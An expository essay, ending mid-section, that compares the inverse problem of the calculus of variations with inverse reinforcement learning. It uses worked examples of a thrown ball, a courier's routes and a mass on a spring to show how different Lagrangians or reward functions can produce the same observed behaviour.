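# Can observed behaviour determine an objective? Lagrangians from trajectories and rewards from demonstrations

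## The two inverse problems and the ambiguity they share

The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is to decide whether a given family of paths makes some integral stationary, and to find every integral for which this is true. The paths are usually the solutions of equations of motion, and the function under the integral sign is called a Lagrangian. Inverse reinforcement learning is a problem of the same form, in which an observer watches an agent make a series of choices and looks for the reward functions that would explain them. Mathematicians have worked on the first problem since the 1880s. Computer scientists took up the second in the late 1990s, partly in the hope that a machine could learn what people want by observing what they do.

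In both fields, the observer tries to infer an objective from behaviour, but different objectives can produce exactly the same behaviour. Part of this ambiguity has a common mathematical source, which is easiest to see after a small example of each problem in the forward direction, from objective to behaviour.

### The action of a thrown ball

A Lagrangian L(t, x, v) is a function of time, position and velocity. Its integral along a path is the action of that path. An extremal is a path at which the action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action the same to first order. An extremal need not minimise the action.

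A one-kilogram ball is thrown straight up from the ground at time 0 and lands at time 2, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. Its usual Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, L = ½v² − 10x, and Newton's laws give the path x = 10t − 5t². The paths a(10t − 5t²) with other values of a leave the ground and return to it at the same times, but rise too high or not high enough. The action of a path in this family is (100/3)(a² − 2a), which is stationary only at a = 1, the real throw.

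A general test has to cover every nearby path. Let η(t) be a small change to the path. After an integration by parts, the first-order change in the action has two pieces:

∫ [∂L/∂x − d/dt(∂L/∂v)] η dt, plus the value of (∂L/∂v)η at the final time minus its value at the initial time.

In the classical problem, every competing path has the same two end points, so η is zero at both and the end pieces vanish. The integral can vanish for every η only if d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, which is the Euler-Lagrange equation. For the ball, ∂L/∂v is v and ∂L/∂x is −10, so the equation is x″ = −10.

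### The return on a courier's route

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that may be partly random. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action (the transition dynamics), and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each transition. It also has a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, that reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onward.

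Consider a courier at a depot, with γ = 0.9. Driving straight to the customer earns 6. The courier can also go by way of a warehouse: the drive there has a reward of −1, and the delivery from the warehouse earns 10. The job ends at the customer. Richard Bellman's equation computes values backwards from later states to earlier ones:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).

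The warehouse is worth 10. From the depot, the warehouse route is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the direct route is worth 6. So the depot is worth 8, and the optimal policy goes through the warehouse. An action's shortfall is how much less it is worth than the state in which the agent takes it, so the direct route has a shortfall of 2.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) matches the state space to the space of positions, the reward function to the Lagrangian, the return to the action, and an optimal trajectory to the motion of the physical system.

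### Where the inverse problems came from

The timeline in Do and Prince's *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2019) begins with Sonin, who solved the problem for a single equation in 1886, and Helmholtz, who stated it in 1887. Jesse Douglas settled the case of two equations in *Solution of the Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations* (1941). His formulation, still the standard one, is to determine whether the solutions of a system of second-order differential equations are the totality of extremals of some integral and, if they are, to find all the integrands. "Totality" is a strong assumption about the data, because it means the observer knows every path the system could follow from every starting position and velocity, far more than a record of one throw.

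Control engineers studied a similar problem. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started with an optimal policy and looked for the criterion functions that lead to it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, named this the inverse problem of optimal control theory and analysed it for linear systems with quadratic costs. The engineers mainly wanted to design controllers, not to infer anyone's preferences. Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, explained that two control laws may need radically different hardware, so a designer would like a criterion that reflects the system's purpose and also yields a law that is light and cheap to build.

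Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem for learning agents in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from an expert, and science, where a researcher wants to know what reward a natural system is optimising. By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two fields began independently and converged on similar mathematics.

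### Why infer a reward when a copy of the behaviour would do?

A developer who wants a machine to act like an expert does not have to infer a reward. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the expert was optimising anything. This may be enough if the task will always look like the recordings.

The reason to infer a reward, rather than copy the policy, is that a reward also applies to situations outside the recordings. A copy of the courier's policy contains only the instruction to go by the warehouse, which doesn't help when the warehouse is shut, whereas the reward function still ranks the remaining routes. Ng and Russell argued more generally that the reward, rather than the policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Economists also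 want estimates that apply outside their data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data contain almost no information about the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under other rates.

Another reason is that for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Chess has an obvious reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but no such formula exists for scrambling an egg or driving well across town. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The routes recommended using this reward were 16 to 24% better by the project's measure of global route quality.

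A reward also allows a machine to do better than its teachers. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the foundations of the field, illustrates this with chess. A program trained only on the games of strong players can become slightly superhuman by combining the best play of many people, but it must optimise something to invent strategies that no player has used. This ability to go beyond the demonstrations can also make an error in the inferred reward harmful. While an imitator stays near the behaviour it has copied, an optimiser may apply a wrong reward in situations where nobody observed the demonstrator, and the demonstrations cannot reveal the error there.

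### Existence, number and use

It helps to ask separately whether any objective fits the behaviour, how many fit, and whether the differences between them matter for what the observer intends to do next.

Douglas noted that a single equation of motion always has a Lagrangian, but he also produced pairs of equations that have none. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward always exists for a fully known policy in a known environment, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The equivalent in mechanics is a Lagrangian that is a total time derivative, which satisfies the Euler-Lagrange equation along every path. Douglas ruled it out by requiring that the equations determine the accelerations. The usual definition of inverse reinforcement learning has no such requirement, so researchers must add a condition to exclude the zero reward.

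The number of fitting objectives is the subject of most of the theory. Whether the number matters depends on the use, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this dependence into a definition. Let f be the function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate, in unlimited quantity. The data might be an optimal policy, or a person's rankings of pairs of trajectories. Let g be the function that takes a reward function and returns whatever the observer wants to compute from it. The data f suffice for the use g if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

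f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Two reward functions belong to the same group under f if we cannot use the data to distinguish them, and to the same group under g if they are interchangeable for the purpose. The ambiguity is harmless when every group under f lies inside a single group under g.

In the courier example, the ambiguity matters for one use of the inferred reward but not for another. The warehouse route, worth 8, would still be optimal if the direct route earned 7.9 instead of 6, so an observer who saw only the optimal policy could not distinguish the two cases. Either reward will do if the aim is to run the same route in the same town. But suppose the town puts a toll of 1 on the road to the warehouse, and the observer wants to predict what the courier will do. The warehouse route is now worth 7, so the courier will still take it if the direct route earns 6, but will drive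 straight to the customer if it earns 7.9.

A better algorithm cannot fix such a failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity, so if f maps two reward functions to the same object, only other data or further assumptions can distinguish them. The function f already assumes a model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom fit the standard models perfectly. Their results also describe the limit of infinite data, so they are an upper bound on what a reward-learning method can recover, and a few hundred demonstrations will leave more ambiguity.

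### Scale and end-point terms

In both fields, some changes to an objective do not affect the behaviour it produces. The simplest is a change of scale. Douglas remarked that L and cL have the same extremals for any nonzero constant c, and multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The two statements differ only in the word "positive", which marks the first difference between the two problems. A stationary point of the action is also a stationary point of minus the action, so −L gives the ball the same motion as L. But an agent that maximises −R minimises R. With the signs of all the rewards reversed, the courier would compare −8 with −6 and drive straight to the customer.

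The other invisible change is an end-point term, an addition whose total along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends. Let ν(t, x) be any function of time and position, and add its total time derivative to the Lagrangian. Along a path from x₁ at time t₁ to x₂ at time t₂, the action grows by

∫ (dν/dt) dt = ν(t₂, x₂) − ν(t₁, x₁).

Adding dν/dt to the integrand L changes the integral by the same amount for every path between the same two end points, so the extremals stay the same. Douglas therefore counted all integrands of the form cL + dν/dt as a single variational problem.

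An end-point term can change how a Lagrangian looks without changing the equation of motion. For the ball, take ν = tx, whose time derivative is x + tv. Adding this to ½v² − 10x gives ½v² − 9x + tv. Anyone who read the strength of gravity off the coefficient of x would now get 9 instead of 10. But ∂L/∂v is now v + t, and its time derivative is x″ + 1, so the Euler-Lagrange equation is x″ + 1 = −9, or x″ = −10 as before.

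Potential shaping is the corresponding change to a reward. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Give the depot a potential of 2, the warehouse 5 and the customer 0. On the warehouse route the additions are

- depot to warehouse: 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5
- warehouse to customer: 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5

The second addition arrives one step later, so the discounted total is 2.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2. The warehouse's potential cancels, leaving minus the depot's potential. The direct route has a single addition, 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Both returns therefore fall by 2, from 8 and 6 to 6 and 4, and the courier's choice doesn't change. Over a path of T steps, the discounted total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate potential is added once and then subtracted one step later with the same discount.

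But the individual rewards are quite different. The reward for driving to the warehouse was −1 and is now 1.5, as if the courier enjoyed the drive.

In continuous time the two constructions become the same one. An agent that discounts at rate ρ maximises the integral of e^(−ρt) times its reward. An addition that depends only on the ends must then be a total derivative with the discount inside it:

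d/dt(e^(−ρt)Φ) = e^(−ρt)(dΦ/dt − ρΦ).

This is Douglas's dν/dt with ν = e^(−ρt)Φ, and it adds dΦ/dt − ρΦ to the reward at each moment. Over a short interval h, the discount factor γ is about 1 − ρh, so the discrete counterpart, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is about h(dΦ/dt − ρΦ). A discount factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to a ρ of about 0.105.

Whether potential shaping matters again depends on what the reward is used for. Shaping lowers the value of each state by that state's potential, so it leaves every shortfall unchanged, and the direct route is 2 worse than the warehouse route under either reward. But it can reverse a comparison between states. Under the original reward the warehouse is worth 10 and the depot 8, while under the shaped reward the warehouse is worth 5 and the depot 6. An observer who wants to know where the courier would be better off starting would therefore reach opposite conclusions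 from the two rewards, even though both imply the same choices. Comparing the value of one state before and after a change is safer, because the state's potential cancels. If the road to the warehouse closes, the depot's value falls by 2 under both rewards.

Shaping also affects learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent which receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one which receives none but starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential therefore acts as an initial guess about value. It changes how the agent behaves while learning, and a good one can speed up learning, but the set of optimal policies stays the same.

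Shaping also makes it hard to measure how far apart two inferred rewards are. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that two reward functions can order every pair of policies the same way while being arbitrarily far apart numerically, or order every pair differently while being arbitrarily close. Jenner and colleagues address the part of this problem due to shaping by choosing one standard representative from each set of rewards that differ only by a potential, much as physicists fix a gauge. The distance between two rewards' representatives is then zero if the rewards differ only by an end-point term.

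### What stays safe when the dynamics are unknown

The telescoping sum does not depend on the transition dynamics, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in any environment with the same states and discount factor. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved the converse, that an addition to the reward must be a potential-shaping term if it preserves the set of optimal policies under all transition dynamics.

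The argument for the converse starts from Jenner and colleagues' result that a bounded reward function is a shaping term exactly when all infinite trajectories from the same starting state earn the same total. If an added reward F is not a shaping term, then two trajectories from some state earn different totals of F. Suppose the original reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal, and the dynamics allow the agent to take either trajectory. Adding F makes one trajectory strictly worse than the other, so some policies are no longer optimal.

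The 1999 proof allows for an observer who knows nothing about which moves are possible, so it includes worlds in which the agent might jump from any state to any other. Most observers know more than this. Someone studying a robot on a grid, for example, may not know where the walls are but knows that the robot can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues prove that such partial knowledge still allows no additions to the reward beyond end-point terms, as long as the graph of possible moves meets one condition. Wherever two different successor states are possible, there must be separate actions that could lead to each. They also give a practical check, which sums the difference between two rewards, with discounting, along two two-step routes with the same start and finish. If the totals disagree for any such pair of routes, the difference between the rewards is not an end-point term.

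Similarly, in mechanics, a term that can be added to every Lagrangian without changing any equation of motion must be, at least locally, the total time derivative of a function of time and position. To show this for a single coordinate, suppose M(t, x, v) is such a term. Then M must satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation along every path. That equation contains the acceleration multiplied by ∂²M/∂v², and since the acceleration is arbitrary, ∂²M/∂v² must be zero. So M = A(t, x) + B(t, x)v. The equation then reduces to ∂A/∂x = ∂B/∂t, which means that, at least locally, A and B are the time and position derivatives of one function ν(t, x), and so M = dν/dt.

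These theorems concern additions that have to be safe everywhere, and an observer who studies one known system faces more ambiguity. Multiplying a given equation of motion by a suitable factor may yield further Lagrangians. For a given policy in a given environment, rewards like the courier's 7.9 fit the observed choices without being shaped versions of the original. An observer of optimal behaviour must therefore expect at least the ambiguity from potential shaping and changes of scale. How much more there is depends on the system and on what the observer knows about it.

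### Fixed ends and free ends

Douglas's problem fixes both end points, and the argument that end-point terms don't affect the choice of path relies on this. In control, the agent usually starts from a given state but may finish in any of many states, so the potential at the final state can influence its choice.

If the ball's height is fixed at time 0 but left open at time 2, the final piece of the first-order change no longer drops out automatically, and the action is stationary only if ∂L/∂v is zero at the end. Under L = ½v² − 10x, this means a final velocity of 0 and a final height of 20 metres. Under the disguised Lagrangian ½v² − 9x + tv, it means v + 2 = 0, which gives a final velocity of −2 and a final height of 16 metres. Both paths obey x″ = −10, but the end-point term has changed which solution of that equation makes the action stationary.

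In a decision process that never ends, the difficulty disappears if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because the last term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The difficulty remains in a process that stops, so Skalse and colleagues require potentials to be zero at terminal states, where the agent stays put and earns nothing more. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the possible final states only need to share the same potential.

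Even with a single terminal state, shaping can change which route is best if the routes to that state differ in length. Suppose every state in the courier's problem, including the customer, has a potential of 30. The shaping term is then 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 on every transition. The direct route has one transition, so its return falls from 6 to 3. The warehouse route has two, so its return falls from 8 to 8 − 3 − 2.7 = 2.3, and the courier switches to the direct route.

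Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as one that loops back to itself forever. The same potential is harmless under that convention, because the agent keeps incurring the penalty of 3 per step after the delivery, and these later penalties exactly cancel the difference between routes. The two conventions agree on the mathematics but differ on whether the penalty stops at the delivery. This matters in practice for someone inferring rewards. No amount of data on the choices of an optimal courier who works without end can settle whether each step carries a hidden penalty of 3. If a developer then gives the inferred reward to a machine whose task ends at the first delivery, that penalty can determine which road the machine takes.

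## One oscillator, many Lagrangians

Lagrangians that give the same equation of motion can differ by much more than a change of scale and an end-point term. For a system with a single coordinate, a short calculation gives all of these Lagrangians, and a mass on a spring shows how different they can be.

### The multiplier equation

Let the equation of motion be x″ = F(t, x, v), and suppose that L is a Lagrangian for it. Written out in full, the Euler-Lagrange equation is

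∂²L/∂t∂v + v ∂²L/∂x∂v + F ∂²L/∂v² − ∂L/∂x = 0.

The system can pass through any position at any velocity, so this must hold for all values of t, x and v, and we may differentiate it with respect to v. Two mixed derivatives cancel. With M written for ∂²L/∂v², what remains is

dM/dt + M ∂F/∂v = 0,

where dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along a motion of the system. The function M is a multiplier. The Euler-Lagrange equation of L is M(x″ − F) = 0, which is the original equation times M, and wherever M is not zero the two have the same solutions. Carl Jacobi studied such functions in the 1840s under the name "last multiplier". Nucci and Tamizhmani (2008), in *Using an old method of Jacobi to derive Lagrangians*, call their link with Lagrangians "almost forgotten" and show that it quickly yields results which other researchers had reached by lengthy calculation.

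The multiplier equation always has solutions, because along each motion it is just an equation for exponential growth or decay. Choose any nonzero value of M for each position and velocity at some starting time. Exactly one motion begins from each of these, and along it

M = M₀ exp(−∫ ∂F/∂v dt).

An exponential is never zero, so M stays nonzero. The guarantee is only local because some equations have motions that go to infinity in a finite time.

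To get from M back to a Lagrangian, integrate twice with respect to v. This introduces two unknown functions:

L = ∫∫ M dv dv + f₁(t, x)v + f₂(t, x).

The equation of motion imposes one condition on f₁ and f₂, which can always be met by choosing a suitable f₂. The remaining freedom only adds an end-point term, so each multiplier M determines the Lagrangian up to end-point terms. For example, the two Lagrangians of the thrown ball, ½v² − 10x and ½v² − 9x + tv, both have M = 1 and differ only by an end-point term.

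To count the Lagrangians, we therefore count the multipliers. If M₁ and M₂ both solve the multiplier equation, their logarithms change at the same rate, −∂F/∂v, along every motion, so the ratio M₂/M₁ is conserved. Conversely, a multiplier times any conserved quantity is another multiplier. Two numbers, such as the initial position and velocity, determine a motion, and every function of those two numbers is conserved. The general Lagrangian therefore contains an arbitrary function of two arguments, whereas rescaling accounts for only one arbitrary number.

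### Two Lagrangians for a mass on a spring

A unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness obeys x″ = −x. The force does not depend on velocity, so ∂F/∂v = 0 and the multipliers are simply the conserved quantities. The constant M = 1 gives the textbook Lagrangian, kinetic minus potential energy:

L₁ = v²/2 − x²/2.

Another conserved quantity is v² + x², twice the energy. Integrating it twice and choosing f₂ to fit gives

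L₂ = v⁴/12 + x²v²/2 − x⁴/4.

To check L₂, note that ∂L₂/∂v = v³/3 + x²v, whose time derivative is (v² + x²)x″ + 2xv². Subtracting ∂L₂/∂x = xv² − x³ leaves

(v² + x²)(x″ + x) = 0.

The bracket v² + x² is positive unless the mass is at rest at the origin, so x″ = −x holds in every other state. In that state the equation places no condition on the acceleration, but this allows no new smooth motions, because a mass moving under x″ = −x conserves its energy and so can never come to rest at the origin. The Lagrangian L₁ + L₂ avoids the exception, since its multiplier 1 + v² + x² is positive everywhere.

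Nucci and Tamizhmani build a second Lagrangian this way for a large class of equations, and for the spring it is half of L₂. Neither L₁ nor L₂ depends explicitly on time, so by Noether's theorem each has a conserved quantity, which is the energy for L₁ and the energy squared for L₂.

The two Lagrangians differ by more than a constant factor c and an end-point term dν/dt. The second derivative of cL₁ + dν/dt with respect to velocity is c, whereas that of L₂ is v² + x², which depends on x and v.

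They also rank other paths differently. Consider paths from x = 0 at time 0 to x = 1 at time 1. The real motion is sin t/sin 1. The paths tᵃ have the same ends, and their actions are

- under L₁: ½[a²/(2a − 1) − 1/(2a + 1)]
- under L₂: a⁴/(12(4a − 3)) + a²/(2(4a − 1)) − 1/(4(4a + 1))

| Path | Action under L₁ | Action under L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| sin t/sin 1 (real motion) | 0.321 | 0.183 |
| t^0.8 | 0.341 | 0.257 |
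| t^1.2 | 0.367 | 0.242 |

The real motion has the lowest action of the three paths under both Lagrangians, but t^0.8 comes second under L₁ and last under L₂. It starts very fast, and the v⁴ term in L₂ grows steeply with speed. That term contributes 0.171 to the action of t^0.8 and only 0.096 to that of t^1.2. An end-point term could not cause the reversal, since all three paths have the same end points.

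We cannot learn this ranking from the spring's motion, however long we record it, because the spring never takes either of the other paths. But the ranking would matter to a machine built to minimise the inferred action. If the real motion were blocked and only the two alternatives remained, the machine would take t^0.8 under L₁ and t^1.2 under L₂. The courier's direct route posed the same problem, because the observed choices could not determine whether its reward was 6 or 7.9.

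### Friction

For much of the twentieth century, physicists cited friction as the standard example of motion with no Lagrangian. Allison, Pearce and Abbott (2014) quote Richard Feynman and Cornelius Lanczos to this effect in *A Variational Approach to the Analysis of Dissipative Electromechanical Systems*. Writers usually cite a 1931 corollary in which P. S. Bauer stated that no variational principle gives the equations of a linear system with constant coefficients and friction. In the same year, Harry Bateman called the damped oscillator "a physically incomplete system", in need of further equations.

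Yet the multiplier equation disposes of the damped oscillator in one line. If x″ + cv + kx = 0, then F = −cv − kx and ∂F/∂v = −c, so dM/dt = cM. One solution is M = e^(ct), which gives

L = e^(ct)(v²/2 − kx²/2).

Its Euler-Lagrange equation is e^(ct)(x″ + cv + kx) = 0, and the exponential is never zero, so x″ + cv + kx = 0. Leone and Haas (2016) point out that the same factor works for a damped particle in any potential.

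Bauer's result holds for the equation exactly as written. If the Euler-Lagrange expression has to be x″ + cv + kx with no factor in front, then M = 1, and the multiplier equation forces c = 0. Udwadia and Cho, in *Lagrangians for Damped Linear Multi-Degree-of-Freedom Systems*, make the same point with Helmholtz's general conditions, which the damped equation fails as it stands but satisfies once multiplied by the exponential. So the dispute was largely about what counts as a variational principle, as *The mixed convolved action* (2011) also concludes. However, *An Action Principle for Action-dependent Lagrangians* (2018) still presents Bauer's corollary as a rigorous proof that the traditional principle fails for friction.

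Bateman's own remedy was to add a variable, y. In the version given by Dreisigmeyer and Young (2004) in *Extending Bauer's corollary to fractional derivatives*, a single Lagrangian in x and y produces the damped equation for x and, for y, the same equation with the sign of the friction term reversed. The second oscillator is there to make the mathematics work and need not exist physically. It is therefore doubtful that y is a subsystem that absorbs the energy x loses, as Physics LibreTexts' *Dissipative Lagrangians* describes it. A 1976 thesis, *On variational principles for dissipative networks and systems*, rejected the physical interpretation of such auxiliary variables and justified them on mathematical grounds alone.

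Taken literally, the exponential Lagrangian describes a different physical system, an oscillator without friction whose mass and stiffness both grow as e^(ct). Udwadia and Cho note that in the underdamped case its energy, averaged over a cycle, stays constant, while the energy of the real damped oscillator decays. They conclude that the Lagrangian is a convenient mathematical tool and "not a physical Lagrangian". Both oscillators follow the same path x(t), so an observer who records only positions cannot tell a damped oscillator from a frictionless one that is getting heavier and stiffer.

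There are many more Lagrangians for the damped oscillator. Nucci and Leach (2007), in *Lagrangians Galore*, generate them from the equation's symmetries, which are transformations of time and position that turn motions into motions. Sophus Lie showed in 1874 that two symmetries of an equation yield a multiplier, as the reciprocal of a 3 × 3 determinant, provided the determinant is not zero. Shifting the clock is one symmetry of the damped oscillator and rescaling x is another. For this pair the determinant is v² − xF, so

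M = 1/(v² + cxv + kx²).

This multiplier does not contain time, whereas the mass in the exponential Lagrangian grew with time. Without friction and with k = 1, it gives the Lagrangian (v/x) arctan(v/x) − ½ log(x² + v²). This form is not obvious from the physics of a spring, and it is undefined whenever the mass passes through the centre, x = 0.

A linear second-order equation has eight independent symmetries and hence 28 pairs of them. Nucci and Leach find that, ignoring constant factors, these pairs give fourteen different multipliers, with or without friction. No two of the resulting Lagrangians differ only by an end-point term. Multiplying any of the fourteen multipliers by a function of the conserved quantities gives more Lagrangians, so fourteen is only the number that this method produces.

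### A test that every equation passes

Udwadia and Cho credit Gaston Darboux with proving in the nineteenth century that a single equation of motion always has a Lagrangian. In one dimension, then, finding an objective that fits the motion is no evidence that the system is optimising anything, because such an objective can be found for any smooth law of motion, even one chosen at random.

Ushveridze (2022), in *Classical Lagrange Formalism for Non-Conservative Dynamical Systems*, extends this to equations with no physical meaning. Any smooth first-order system with an even number of variables, and laws that do not change with time, has infinitely many Lagrangians. If the number is odd, adding a constant dummy variable makes it even. These Lagrangians treat velocities as separate variables, so they do not contradict Douglas's discovery that some pairs of second-order equations have no Lagrangian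 of the usual kind.

In the case of two variables, the construction shows how little such an objective may contain. Let H be a conserved quantity and let T be a function that increases by one per unit of time along every motion, like the phase angle of the oscillator. Ushveridze's Lagrangian is

L = H(dT/dt − 1).

Making its action stationary with respect to H gives dT/dt = 1, and making it stationary with respect to T gives dH/dt = 0. The action is zero for every real motion. The Lagrangian was built from these same two equations, so it adds nothing to what the observer already knew.

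Over more than half a period, even the ordinary oscillator does not minimise or maximise its action. This holds for L₁ and for any other Lagrangian of the spring whose multiplier M keeps one sign. All motions of the form B sin t leave the origin at time 0 and return to it at time π, half a period later. Each of them makes the action stationary, so they all have the same action between those two points. Replacing the first half period of a longer motion with that of a neighbouring motion therefore leaves the action unchanged but creates a corner at time π. Rounding off the corner lowers the action when M is positive and raises it when M is negative, so the original motion is not a minimum in the first case or a maximum in the second. It only makes the action stationary, which is a much weaker property than the optimality that inverse reinforcement learning attributes to an agent.

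### Can physics pick one out?

A physicist may have no doubt about whether to choose L₁ or L₂, because the textbook Lagrangian is simpler, has more symmetry, and leads to the right quantum theory. Each of these considerations narrows the set of possible Lagrangians, but each relies on something besides the observed motion.

One simplicity requirement is that the Lagrangian be quadratic in velocity, as kinetic energy usually is. Then M can depend only on t and x. For the spring, the multiplier equation becomes ∂M/∂t + v ∂M/∂x = 0 for every v, which makes M a constant. Only L₁ survives, apart from scale and end-point terms. Some systems now fail the existence test. For example, a particle with the drag law x″ = −v³ has no Lagrangian quadratic in velocity. Forbidding explicit time dependence is a weaker restriction. For the spring, it allows every multiplier that is a function of v² + x², and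 so both L₁ and L₂. It does exclude the damped oscillator if the Lagrangian must also be smooth at the resting point. The multiplier grows as e^(ct) as the motion settles to rest, so a multiplier that depended only on x and v would have to become infinite there. A system can therefore fail under such rules, but failure indicates friction, and a frictionless spring passes even though it pursues nothing.

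Leach and Nucci (2008), in *Lie Groups and Quantum Mechanics*, propose choosing the Lagrangian with the most Noether symmetries, which are the symmetries of the equation that also preserve the action, up to an end-point term. Of the spring's fourteen Lagrangians, L₁ has five of these symmetries and the rest have two or three.

The rule is less decisive than this suggests. Some transformations of time and position turn the spring's motions into one another but change the action. Applying one of them to L₁ produces a new Lagrangian for the same equation, with just as many symmetries as L₁. The multiplier (x cos t − v sin t)⁻³ arises in this way, and it was absent from the list of fourteen only because the recipe did not generate it. For another equation the tie appears within the list itself. Nucci and Tamizhmani (2008), in *Lagrangians for dissipative nonlinear oscillators*, study x″ + 3xv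 + x³ = 0 and find two Lagrangians with the full five symmetries, with multipliers proportional to

1/(v + x²)³ and 1/(t²x² + t²v − 2tx + 2)³.

One could prefer the multiplier that does not depend explicitly on t, but that is an additional rule. The two authors nevertheless suggest that maximal symmetry identifies "the physical Lagrangian".

Quantum measurements can distinguish between Lagrangians that give the same classical motions, so the choice need not rest on preference. In Feynman's formulation, every path contributes to the probability of an outcome, with a phase set by its action, including paths the classical system would never take. The standard quantum oscillator has energy levels n + ½ for n = 0, 1, 2, …, in suitable units. *To what extent do the Classical Equations of Motion Determine the Quantization* compares this oscillator with one whose Hamiltonian, the function of position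 and momentum that replaces the Lagrangian in quantum theory, is x cosh p. This Hamiltonian also gives x″ = −x and corresponds to the multiplier 1/√(x² + v²). Its energy levels are two units apart and extend downwards without limit, so a measured spectrum with a lowest level rules it out.

A spectrum does not always identify the Hamiltonian. *Bound states of Newton's equivalent finite square well* (2018) describes a family of Hamiltonians for the oscillator, all with the same classical motion, that have the same energy levels up to a constant shift but different wavefunctions. A classical Lagrangian does not determine a unique quantum theory either. When Leach and Nucci described the ordinary spring by the coordinate −1/x instead of x, two standard quantisation procedures gave physically impossible results, and a third gave the correct lowest level of ½. They therefore require the procedure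 to preserve the Noether symmetries. *Quantization of quadratic Liénard-type equations by preserving Noether symmetries* (2014) applies this requirement to nonlinear equations and recovers oscillator spectra. But a quantum theory chosen by the symmetry rule can't also be independent support for that rule. Such support has to come from measured spectra, which no record of classical trajectories contains.

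A classical experiment can also separate L₁ from L₂, if we are willing to assume how the objective changes when the surroundings do. Push the mass with a constant force f, and suppose that the push adds fx to the Lagrangian and leaves the rest alone. Then L₁ predicts x″ = −x + f, while L₂ predicts

x″ = −x + f/(x² + v²).

At x = 1 and v = 1, the push has half as much effect under L₂ as under L₁. At x = 0.1 and v = 0, it has a hundred times as much. Real springs follow L₁. The experiment distinguishes L₁ from L₂ only if we assume that the push enters as fx. Without that assumption, the pushed spring is again described by a single equation of motion, which has infinitely many Lagrangians.

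## Pairs of equations that have many Lagrangians, one or none

A single equation of motion always has a Lagrangian, so an observer learns nothing about the system by finding one. A pair of equations in two coordinates can have no Lagrangian. It can also have exactly one, apart from scale and end-point terms, which never happens with one coordinate. Douglas worked out how to distinguish these cases, and his method is simple enough to try by hand.

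### The multiplier becomes a matrix

Let two coordinates y and z obey y″ = F and z″ = G, where F and G may depend on time, on both positions and on both velocities. Suppose that L is a Lagrangian for the pair, and write its second derivatives with respect to the velocities as

p = ∂²L/∂y′², q = ∂²L/∂y′∂z′, r = ∂²L/∂z′².

The two Euler-Lagrange equations of L are then

- p(y″ − F) + q(z″ − G) = 0
- q(y″ − F) + r(z″ − G) = 0

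The matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) replaces the single factor M from the spring example. Each Euler-Lagrange equation combines the two equations of motion. We can recover the equations of motion from these combinations only if the matrix has an inverse, so pr − q² must not be zero.

A matrix chosen at random will not come from any Lagrangian. The requirements it has to meet are the Helmholtz conditions, and Douglas proved that a matrix which meets them always yields a Lagrangian:

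- The matrix is symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter.
- ∂p/∂z′ = ∂q/∂y′ and ∂r/∂y′ = ∂q/∂z′. Without this, p, q and r could not be second derivatives of one function.
- Along each motion, the entries change at rates that depend on how the forces vary with velocity. For p the rule is dp/dt = −(∂F/∂y′)p − (∂G/∂y′)q. If the forces do not depend on velocity, all three entries stay constant along every motion.
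- At every instant the entries satisfy an algebraic equation Ap + Bq + Cr = 0, whose coefficients come from F and G.

With one coordinate, only the third condition has any content. It is the multiplier equation, which always has a solution. The fourth condition is new, and it is the main reason a pair of equations can fail. For forces that do not depend on velocity it becomes

−(∂F/∂z)p + (∂F/∂y − ∂G/∂z)q + (∂G/∂y)r = 0.

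For ordinary kinetic energy, p = r = 1 and q = 0, and the equation reduces to ∂F/∂z = ∂G/∂y, the usual test for whether a force comes from a potential. Other matrices allow forces that fail this test.

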